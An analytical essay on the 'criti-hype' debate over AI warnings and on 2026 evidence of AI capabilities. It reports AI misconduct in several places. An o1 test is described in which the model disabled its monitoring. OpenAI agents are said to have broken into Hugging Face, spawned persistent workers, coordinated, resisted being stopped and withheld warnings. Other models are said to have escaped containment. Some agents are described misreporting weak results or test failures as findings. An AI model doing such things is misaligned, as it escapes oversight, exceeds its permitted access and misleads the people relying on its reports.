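Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the name for this charge, *criti-hype*, in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. Seymour quotes his definition of it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A company promises that its invention will change everything. A critic believes the promise but predicts that the results will be horrible instead of good. The public hears the same forecast from the company and its opponents, and concludes that the change is certain.

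Vinsel's main example was social media. The 2020 documentary *The Social Dilemma* and Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* both describe companies that know their users well enough to steer what they do. Facebook sells advertising by making much the same claim. Vinsel objected that the critics had credited the companies with unproven powers. Such criticism might well have encouraged advertisers to spend more. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw recounts how the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow mocks the supposed power to steer users as a "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps trying to sell to investors.

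The example works because the critics and the salesmen both claimed that targeted advertising controls people. But it also depends on that claim being false, or at least badly exaggerated. If Facebook could steer its users, the documentary would be an accurate warning that also pleased some advertisers. So people have to establish that a criticism exaggerates before they can call it criti-hype.

Vinsel later extended the complaint to scholars' choice of subjects. *Start Where the Pain Is*, published by Critical Studies of Education & Technology, summarizes his 2024 argument that progressive academics deplore the harms of technology in public but prefer to study the latest "emerging" inventions, which few people use yet and have not hurt anyone. Nordmann had said something similar about nanotechnology. The complaint fits AI less well, since ChatGPT already had 300 million weekly users in 2024.

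### Four claims that travel together

People who bring Vinsel's charge against AI usually have more than one thing in mind:

- Companies and many of their critics exaggerate what AI can do.
- Warnings about AI help the companies that make it.
- People who adopt the industry's vocabulary have already conceded too much.
- Refusing to use AI is a legitimate way of engaging with it.

Each of these can be true without the others. Someone might want governments to ban superintelligence, for example, because they expect it to work. A warning can also help a company without being exaggerated. If a manufacturer truthfully says that its new explosive could flatten a city block, the army may want to buy it.

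**Exaggeration.** Bender and Hanna defend the first claim in *The AI Con*. According to Phillips's summary, they describe AI as elaborate autocomplete that regularly invents facts and citations, and treat talk of existential risk as a scam. Bender and several colleagues had earlier called language models "stochastic parrots", programs that stitch together likely patterns of words without understanding them.

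Seymour makes a more precise argument about goals. He writes that a language model is a fixed function with no more inner purpose than a thermostat. When researchers say it has a goal, they are describing a regularity in its output. The usual story of catastrophe treats that regularity as a cause, which supposedly leads the machine to want to survive, resist changes to its aims and gather resources. Seymour thinks criti-hype exploits this shift in the meaning of "goal".

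He is right that nobody can deduce a wish to survive from the word "goal". Anyone who expects a model to resist being switched off needs evidence from its behaviour. But a model can be dangerous without an inner life. A chess program has no desire to win, and it will still take a careless player's queen. Likewise, if a model's outputs regularly lead towards some result across many situations, including new ones, that is a problem for people who stand in the way.

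How much companies exaggerate is a factual question, and the answer changes as the models change. "Autocomplete" was a fairer summary of what chatbots could do in 2021 than it is now.

**Commercial benefit.** Seymour thinks Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, but he describes how sincere fear can still lead people to build an industry. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 as a rival to Google's DeepMind, partly because they worried about uncontrolled AI. They treated the danger as a reason to build AI, as Anthropic's founders later did.

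Bostrom and others were telling the extinction story before OpenAI had anything to sell. That is a problem for Ball, who presents the story in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* as one that the AI industry itself has imposed. It is not a problem for Seymour's version, which depends only on the weaker claim that the fear was useful to the companies once they existed.

The benefit might also be political. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences* argues that people who accept the "myth of superintelligence" regulate AI in ways that suit the industry, and that Sam Altman promoted the idea for this reason when governments began to discuss rules after ChatGPT's release. The blog does not explain how this works, but plausibly legislators who are busy preparing for a future machine leave today's products alone. A company's enthusiasm for warnings is not enough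 to show whether they have raised investment or crowded out present concerns.

Bender traces the trouble to the term "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy and three colleagues used in a 1955 grant proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College. They wanted to work on programming languages, neural networks and several other subjects, and needed a label that would tie these together, attract money and distinguish them from Norbert Wiener's rival field of cybernetics. They presented the idea that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence as a "conjecture", so they did not have to support it.

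Bender also distinguishes between the things researchers mean by a "general" system. They may mean that it can handle examples it has not seen before, that engineers can train the same kind of algorithm for many jobs, or that it can learn as flexibly as a person. She objects that researchers have passed off very large datasets, or tests with many parts, as evidence of generality, and then made claims about machine understanding that the evidence did not support.

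This advice is useful for reading a press release but less useful for judging whether AI matters, because people can exaggerate something real to promote it. According to the Norse sagas, Erik the Red chose the name Greenland to attract settlers. The name misled people about what the island was like, but the island existed. Bender's description of AI as a set of separate, purpose-built systems is also only partly true now. It fits a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, but not a single language model that translates, writes software and solves mathematical problems.

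The argument about vocabulary has spread to politics. LPE Project's *the real ai threat is the bubble not the apocalypse* complains that some American policymakers worry about electricity or children's mental health while still assuming that AI will reshape the economy, which makes them "critics, not skeptics". Bernie Sanders is the usual example. According to an essay in The Nation (2026), he repeats stories that the industry tells to exaggerate its products, whereas Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez listens to experts and to victims of deepfakes. Hanna and Bender's podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026) is about his "descent into doomerism".

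The charge that warnings about AI help the companies is hard to apply to Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence permanently. No company would pay for an advertising campaign that led to a law against its most ambitious product. Sanders may still be wrong about what AI can do, but critics who say he helps the industry would have to argue that he does so by accident and that the help outweighs the ban he is asking for.

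**Refusal.** Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, criticise people who acknowledge the harms of AI but want to allow for good uses of it. They call this middle ground "untenable" and list the responses they keep getting from people who hold it. Some hear criticism of a product as an accusation against its users. Some point to a person with a real need, such as a patient who can't get medical advice, as if the need proved that a chatbot met it. Others object that critics fly on aeroplanes. Others say that they check every output and are not losing their skills, and Bender and Muldowney ask how they would know.

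They suggest naming the specific tool instead of defending "AI" in general. Optical character recognition, which turns a picture of a page into text, has helped reporters for years, and journalists who rely on it owe nothing to OpenAI. For any other tool, they suggest asking what need it would fill, what evidence shows that it works, and how else one might meet that need.

Someone who goes through those questions and then declines has engaged with AI more seriously than many people who use it daily. The argument that everyone in the middle must choose a side is weaker. Bender and Muldowney exempt character recognition by excluding it from the category, but people can make similar distinctions among the uses of a language model, letting it transcribe a faded manuscript but not write a diagnosis. Bender and Muldowney would reply that even the good use lends respectability to "clearly bad actors".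 That objection concerns particular companies and is much weaker against a university that runs a freely available model on its own computers, though the university would still have to answer for how the model's developers obtained the training data.

### The "fake and sucks" dispute

In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton provoked an argument in which people mixed nearly all of these claims together. He had just attended a conference in Berkeley for engineers, safety researchers and officials, and had noticed how little they had in common with the critics he read online. In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, he divided critics of AI into two camps. He wrote that those outside the industry mostly hold that AI "is fake and sucks", while those who build it or study it closely hold that it is "real and dangerous". He sided with the second camp.

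Newton used "real" to mean that AI was a genuine innovation, likely to support a large and profitable industry. He pointed to ChatGPT's users and to the quarter of a trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure the following year. He also kept a file of news stories about things AI had done, including halving an Australian bank's customer losses to scams and reproducing the lost voice of a man with a paralysing disease.

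Newton's main target was Gary Marcus. Marcus had published questions that the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 got absurdly wrong, and the later GPT-4 answered them correctly. Newton thought sceptics were focusing on what AI did worst while engineers improved the best it could do. He cited a test in which OpenAI's model o1 tried to disable its monitoring 5% of the time when it was told to pursue a goal and given information suggesting it would be shut down. He feared that people who kept hearing that AI was a bubble would not prepare for systems like that.

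Marcus replied the next day, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, that he had never called AI fake. He used speech recognition and satellite navigation almost every day, and he expected machines to match human intelligence eventually, though not soon and not just by making language models bigger. He thought language models were overrated and already dangerous. A program that can't tell truth from falsehood is well suited to propaganda, and an army that lets an unreliable program choose targets will kill the wrong people.

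The two men were surprisingly close on what to do. Marcus would have bet heavily that returns from larger models were diminishing, but he "wouldn’t bet the entire species on it". He thought even a 5% chance that he was wrong meant governments should start preparing at once, beginning with a treaty that might take ten years. Marcus was making the argument from expected value even though he thought the industry was overselling its product.

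Ongweso (2024), in *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots*, attacked Newton's idea of evidence, arguing that the number of people who use a product cannot explain why employers introduce it, what it does to their workers or how the company plans to make money. Marcus, in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, quotes Ongweso's verdict that readers were getting something "indistinguishable from corporate copy". The complaint has some force, because Newton defined "real" in commercial terms, and a product such as chewing gum can support a profitable industry without being powerful or dangerous.

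Dave Karpf made the most useful contribution in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, where he distinguished two ways a technology can go wrong. It may work as its makers promised, but on such a scale that it produces results nobody expected, or it may never work properly and important institutions come to depend on it anyway.

His example of dependence on a faulty product was ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that is supposed to tell police where someone has fired a gun. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported on it as a technology that worked, and raised the question of privacy. Twelve years later, the paper covered an audit that found ShotSpotter wasted New York officers' time. In the meantime, Karpf writes, police forces had spent millions, failed to solve crimes and harassed Black residents. Critics who had worried only about microphones that hear everything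 had accepted the company's account of its product, much as Vinsel's social media critics did, but the damage came from false alarms.

Newton's labels did not cover a technology that was both a failure and a danger. Karpf thought journalists should ask, for example, both whether AI-guided weapons should be built and whether they hit the targets their makers say they hit.

Karpf was also less forgiving than Newton of wrong predictions by powerful people. When Elon Musk said that his tunnelling company would make high-speed trains obsolete, Karpf took this as an attempt to stop a competing public railway, and the company's later failure would not undo the effect. He therefore judges a mistaken forecast more harshly the more power its author has, which is sensible for deciding whom to scrutinise but not for deciding which forecasts are right.

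Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, replied with *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, which lists several kinds of skeptics: cognitive scientists who doubt that language models can reason, linguists who enjoy studying them, novelists and artists, teachers, scholars of technology and oppression such as Bender, and researchers like Narayanan and Kapoor who like AI and think people should calm down about doom. Willison (2024), a programmer who accepted his own place on the list, counted at least nine groups. For nearly every group, Riley asked whether its members thought AI was fake or that it sucked, and the answer was almost always no. Teachers, he wrote, worry about chatbots because they work well enough to do a student's homework. Only the writers he called neo-Luddites, such as the journalist Ed Zitron, came close to Newton's description.

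Two years later, Newton's view of how AI's abilities would develop looks better than his critics'. Models improved much faster than people who expected diminishing returns had predicted. But new training methods contributed a good deal to that improvement, and Marcus had said that progress would need more than extra data and computing power. The critics were right about the structure of the debate, because whether AI works and whether it does harm are separate questions, and Newton had allowed only two of the possible combinations of answers. Karpf reported that Newton defended this division as fair in a follow-up.

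### What a motive to exaggerate proves

Leigh Phillips wrote his reply in *Jacobin* for readers who were inclined to agree with Seymour. He admits the suspicion is reasonable, because Silicon Valley promoted cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and earlier generations were told that overpopulation, the millennium bug or a particle accelerator would ruin them. But he points out that the boy who cried wolf does meet a wolf at the end of the fable, and he argues that a plausible motive "should not substitute for examining evidence".

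Phillips adds that many of the people who warn about AI have nothing to sell. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned about the danger AI poses to banks' systems. Britain's AI Security Institute has shifted its focus from ethical questions to cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. Phillips also cites academics and whistleblowers. He says one can find extinction implausible and still conclude that AI is much more dangerous than people who talk of criti-hype admit.

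Bailey and Hubinger are warning about different things. A central banker's concern about bank software is good evidence that AI is capable enough to threaten that software, but it is hardly any evidence that AI will kill everyone by 2036.

A speaker's interest affects how much weight a warning deserves. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, then hears one person warn about it.

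| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Listener's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive who profits from warning in either case | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| A researcher with nothing to gain | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| An executive who would usually hide a real danger | 40% | 80% | about 5% |

If the executive would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, the listener has learned nothing and should go on believing what they believed before. The argument from motive normally gives the listener a reason to disregard only the testimony, not anything else they know about AI. Seymour's claim on social media that AI risk is "100 percent bullshit", which Phillips quotes, goes much further.

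The bottom row shows how a motive could count against a warning. Tobacco companies concealed what they knew about cancer. If AI companies did the same, one that talked freely about its product's dangers would probably not believe in them. The events of 2026 do not fit this very well. Phillips reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta admitted that their own models had also escaped containment during tests. If such stories were good advertising, the two companies had a reason to publish theirs first. They may have searched their records only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted them to, but companies that saw such stories as a marketing opportunity would not have waited for that.

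A witness's value also depends on having separate evidence, not only on independence from the industry's money. If a second researcher with nothing to gain reaches the same conclusion from separate evidence, the listener's belief should rise from 25% to 50%, but it should stay at 25% if the second has simply read the first. Likewise, twenty newspapers that quote Hubinger should count as one witness. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for a British campaign against AI, complains that journalists repeated the 10% figure for extinction and seldom asked where it came from.

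Motives can mislead sceptics too. Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. But a newsletter writer whose subscribers enjoy hearing that AI is a fraud also has an interest. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu checks the forecasts of one of the best-known sceptics, including a 2024 claim that Meta, Google and Microsoft were dying. Luu discloses having once failed a telephone interview at an AI lab and having no more to gain from AI than any other index fund owner. These disclosures let readers judge how much to discount Luu's assessment, but they still have to look at the predictions.

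### How to tell a warning from a pitch

It is easy to confuse whether a speaker believes a warning, whether the warning is true, and whether it helps the speaker's employer. Coxon's resignation is evidence that he believes his warning, because a person who is merely promoting a company does not usually give up a job there, but he could still be wrong. Hubinger's decision to stay is harder to interpret, since he might stay because he hopes to reduce the danger, because he likes the work, or both.

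A speaker's requests often help show whether a warning about AI is also advertising. An executive who says that AI could be catastrophic and asks for money to build it carefully is making a sales pitch, even if an honest one. Asking for binding limits on one's own company is different because those limits would cost it money, though a large company may also welcome rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. To judge whether a company is seeking that advantage, one can check whether the rules fall hardest on the most advanced models, whether the company still supports them when a bill is close to passing, and whether it tells legislators the same things about its products as it tells customers and shareholders.

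Detail also matters because it gives people something to check, which a bare probability of extinction does not. Jones objects that neither Coxon nor Hubinger gave any evidence, and the magazine publisher Nathan Robinson asked what the mechanism was supposed to be. Part of the answer is in Seymour's own article, which describes an AI that hides a mistaken goal, copies itself to other systems, takes over laboratories or weapons and pays people to help. People can investigate each step, for example by testing whether models conceal things from their developers or can copy themselves out of a secure system.

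The companies hold much of the relevant information, so ignoring insiders would leave the public to guess. Outsiders can instead demand the records. When a platform's operator reports that another company's agents broke into it, the platform's logs provide a way to check the report, and their contents don't depend on that other company's share price or sincerity.

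## How strong the evidence is that AI will matter this much

People can check much of the evidence about AI's importance without trusting anyone who warns about it or sells it. The argument for paying attention requires only a substantial chance of very large effects, not a confident forecast. Engineers in a river town plan for a flood with a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening in any year, even though they don't predict that it will happen. The 5% threshold in the earlier worked example rested on invented figures, but evidence much too weak to show that AI will remake society by 2030 can still justify learning about it.

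A result is evidence about whether AI will matter this much only if it would be surprising in a world where AI stays an ordinary technology, like the spreadsheet. Many impressive demonstrations and embarrassing mistakes don't meet this standard.

### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of AI's progress is the *time horizon*, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents and fits a curve that shows how their chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the curve passes 50%. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, so the time horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage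 rather than how long the model works.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. That is roughly tenfold growth each year. If that rate continued, the horizon would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

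People often read too much into these numbers. METR compares its timed workers to new employees or freelancers, who know nothing about a project's history and take longer than someone familiar with it. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on average across two-hour tasks, not on each one. On tasks of about that length, the older model GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

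The task lengths are also uncertain. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn a 27-hour horizon into 12 or 62 hours.

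Lewis (2026) makes a more basic criticism in *General capability*, arguing that AI ability has no true scale. One extra degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but nobody can say that one more point on a benchmark, or one more doubling of task length, is always the same increase in ability. This is a good reason to distrust claims that AI is improving "exponentially" or has "hit a wall". It weakens claims about what AI can already do less, because whether an agent has finished a day's programming doesn't depend on how ability is scaled.

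Forecasters find the trend hard to use even over short periods. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast with a median guess of 24 hours for the end of 2026. Within weeks a new model had reached about 12 hours, and the forecaster decided the guess was too low. The November figure was 27 hours, close to the original guess, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

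### Problems with checkable answers

The clearest evidence of AI's ability in 2026 came from mathematics. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science. In November Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow called it the year's most important result in his field so far. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the help of AI appeared the same month.

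In *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an essay that *MIT Technology Review* published in Japanese, Gebru and Bender (2026) argue that the summer's mathematical results were less original than they looked. The originality of the Navier–Stokes work is still disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and a researcher at Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. But borrowed ideas cannot explain all the results, since experts had failed to settle VP ≠ VNP for more than forty years.

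It is harder to judge how far success in mathematics carries over to other work. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in October that OpenAI had released manuscripts that month with solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to an unreleased model, or about 9%. That is a remarkable result in mathematics, where a proof checker can often reject the failures with little effort. A hospital could not use a system that way, because it has no comparable way to identify the one good treatment plan in eleven.

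Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found in its own data that progress had sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics. Companies have trained their models hardest in these subjects because a computer can check the answers, so the speed-up may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

### Work that needs judgement

Epoch AI also tried giving its staff's work to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as planning a research project and designing a graphic, graded by the standards Epoch applies to employees. In October the leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye still consider this a failure, because Epoch would reject or send back every piece if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22%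 of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ greatly in usefulness.

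"None on any task" understates what AI can do, because Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task that Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try and that Epoch now partly automates. A test that drops tasks once AI can do them will always make AI look unable to do the job. The scores are more informative, and the best one rose from 65% to 82% within a month, if the two rounds are comparable.

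The most careful test of AI as a researcher is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, both submitted to a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, web access and $3,000 of model credit. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote. The agents could not look up the answers because nobody had published them, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

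The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave their papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They finished with more than half their credit unspent, even though dozens of rounds of AI review had never recommended acceptance. When reviewers found a flaw in the design, the agents added a caveat instead of changing the design.

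Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the trials with an OpenAI model and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures were not specific to one company's system. Stronger models have come out since, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to run such trials regularly.

Larger tests give a broadly similar picture but are harder to interpret. *Into the Unknown* (2026) covers 135 submissions by nine agents working on open scientific problems, and almost every paper scored zero under its strictest marking. But 128 of the submissions lacked adequate files or records, such as a plan written before the experiments, so some of the zeros may be due more to poor record-keeping than to poor science. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their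 own questions. AI reviewers rated their papers high for correctness and low for novelty and generality, though AI reviewers are doubtful judges of novelty.

METR's November evaluation also included tasks of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Yet METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at this work, while models from a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. AI's judgement therefore seems to be improving, but from a low level and at a speed that nobody can yet measure well.

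Ramez Naam thinks the gap between AI's performance on tests and in real work undermines most forecasts of superintelligence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he used new data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Benchmarks implied that the same models could complete, with 80% success, tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data showed and 41 times as long as Google's showed. At the 33-to-1 ratio, eight hours on a benchmark corresponds to about 15 minutes of ordinary work.

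Naam also lists objections to his own argument. Employees may have assigned some tasks that nobody could have done, and Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be well ahead of the other two companies. METR's timed workers started without any background knowledge, which lengthens the benchmark horizon. These points could shrink the gap considerably, but they would have to account for a factor of more than thirty to close it.

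### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Much of the case for very rapid change depends on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. The leading companies' own evidence about it conflicts.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, records no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's progress, according to the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and an internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains in an interview that The News International reported in late November.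 He may have been referring to different models. If not, the October report deserves more weight, because it rests on measurements over time and an executive has commercial reasons to make the remark.

METR reached a very different conclusion about Anthropic, which had given it unusual access to internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Some well-informed people had expected a much smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

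Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public mainly has a graph of Anthropic's scores on an internal index. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fitted other lines to the same points and got a speed-up of 1.6 to 1.7 times after allowing for a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced a larger type of model. He also noticed that two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. METR's judgement is still some evidence, because METR saw the redacted data and does not sell AI, but it is much weaker evidence than a result that other researchers can reproduce.

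In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, tries to work out what such a speed-up would involve. She reasons that progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If total progress doubles to four units while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, so they are improving three times as fast. Because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, tripling the output of new methods without extra computing power takes nine times as much research labour in her simple model. Her range for this step is about 4 to 9 times, and she raises it to about 10 because new ideas become harder to find.

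That matches informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about 12 times. But the figure depends on the model's assumptions, and if the true acceleration is nearer 1.3 than 2, far less labour is required. Cotra adds that extending the trend would bring superintelligence within a year, but she calls this extrapolation naive. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow the process down, so outsiders cannot tell how naive the extrapolation is.

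Randomly assigning people to different models can separate AI's contribution from hiring and other factors. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment of this kind. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they worked roughly 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence that newer models help more with one well-defined job. The experiment did not test choosing which job to do, which is where the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' work were weakest.

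Another sign of acceleration comes from *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers track its *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. On 22 November OpenAI published its record of this loss on its own code. METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, although such declines usually slow. Broad indexes of model capabilities showed no matching acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use a longer output. Better prediction may therefore take time to produce better work, or may never fully do so. Predicting one company's code is also a narrow test, and AI now writes much of that code, which might make it easier for another model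 to predict.

### Jobs and laboratories

If AI were already transforming the economy, employment figures should show some sign of it. Fortune reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. The bank also estimates that construction tied to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the earlier trend would suggest, so building AI may now be creating more jobs than companies say AI has destroyed.

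The layoffs figure depends on the reasons companies give. A manager who hired too many people may blame AI, and one who fears bad publicity may not mention it. The figure also leaves out vacancies that companies never filled because software could do the work, and those may be the larger effect.

US unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to HRD America, although hiring had stalled and employers had cut 6,000 jobs overall. On unemployment, deBoer's bet that the economy will stay normal until 2029 looks safe so far. The rate rules out mass replacement of workers up to now, but it is weak evidence about the next ten years. A technology can spread for a long time before it changes a national average, as the theory of bottlenecks predicts.

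Noah Smith (2026) expects the delay to last. In *Roundup #87*, he argues that AI can replace people entirely only if it works unsupervised for long periods, and that this will always be risky, so someone will have to keep the machines on task. This describes present agents reasonably well, but it assumes that supervision will keep needing many people. One supervisor with fifty agents could still put many colleagues out of work.

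Science may change sooner than employment, since scientists can adopt a tool without reorganising a company. In September Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers concluded that AI moves the delay to later stages, such as testing and checking.

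Two of the three organisations behind the survey sell or develop AI, and people are unreliable judges of how much time a tool saves them. The answers about the backlog are more convincing because they do little to promote the product. They are also directly relevant to Karnofsky's definition, under which AI could become transformative by automating science. AI currently seems to produce ideas faster than laboratories can test them.

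### The Hugging Face attack

In the summer of 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own systems and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In Smith's account, OpenAI had told long-running agents to pursue a single goal and never give up. The agents looked for ways to cheat at the task. They started new agents, left messages for one another and learned from what others had tried, so the effort outlasted the agents that had begun it. People found them very hard to stop. No agent warned anyone, and at least one chose not to because it classed a warning as "social engineering", which it had been trained to avoid.

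OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an independent one. METR later described gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in July, when OpenAI did not monitor its training runs at all. OpenAI said in October that it now monitors every training run of this kind for its most capable models. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving. In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, which Australia's prime minister called "completely unacceptable".

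Connecting any government's policy to the Hugging Face attack alone is harder. Reuters reports that six companies have agreed, under the voluntary White House accord, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Those auditors will have had no part in the safeguards that failed in the summer.

People disagree about what the attack means. Smith reports that many people in the technology industry saw it as a first step towards AI taking over, while others compared it to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and prompted people to improve internet security. Gebru and Bender blame the companies' poor security and think the phrase "rogue model" lets a company shift responsibility onto its product.

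The philosopher Ken Archer and the computer science student Nobel Suhendra (2026) reject the idea of rogue AI for a different reason in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*. They point to a contradiction in the usual fear, which assumes a machine with enough general intelligence to overcome any obstacle but too little to notice that its instructions have become absurd. A person whose plan keeps failing can step back and ask whether the plan made sense. Archer and Suhendra believe language models cannot do this, and call them "plot extenders" that carry on whatever story their instructions have begun. They think the agents at Hugging Face had reached the limits of their generality and were in no sense rebelling.

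This fits the evidence quite well. Smith also describes the agents as extremely obedient, and the research agents that kept adding caveats to a failed design showed a similar inability to step back. But the argument is less reassuring than it seems, and Archer and Suhendra themselves say the risks are real. An agent that cannot question a bad plan may be more dangerous for that reason, especially if it is good at breaking into computers. The contradiction is also less complete than they suggest, because an agent might fully understand that its makers would object and carry on anyway if training had rewarded only finishing the task.

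The attack shows that present systems can cause serious trouble outside a test without anyone intending it. It does not show that they seek power. It also does not show whether better security would have stopped them. Knowing that would help distinguish a passing problem from a lasting one.

### Three claims about how much AI matters

The claim that AI already matters a great deal has strong support that does not depend on forecasts. AI has settled mathematical questions that experts had failed to answer for decades, it writes most of the code at some of the companies that build it, and prime ministers now deal with its failures. Confidence in the claim should fall if companies cut back their use of AI once they had to pay its full cost, or if careful studies found that the time AI saves scientists does not lead to more discoveries.

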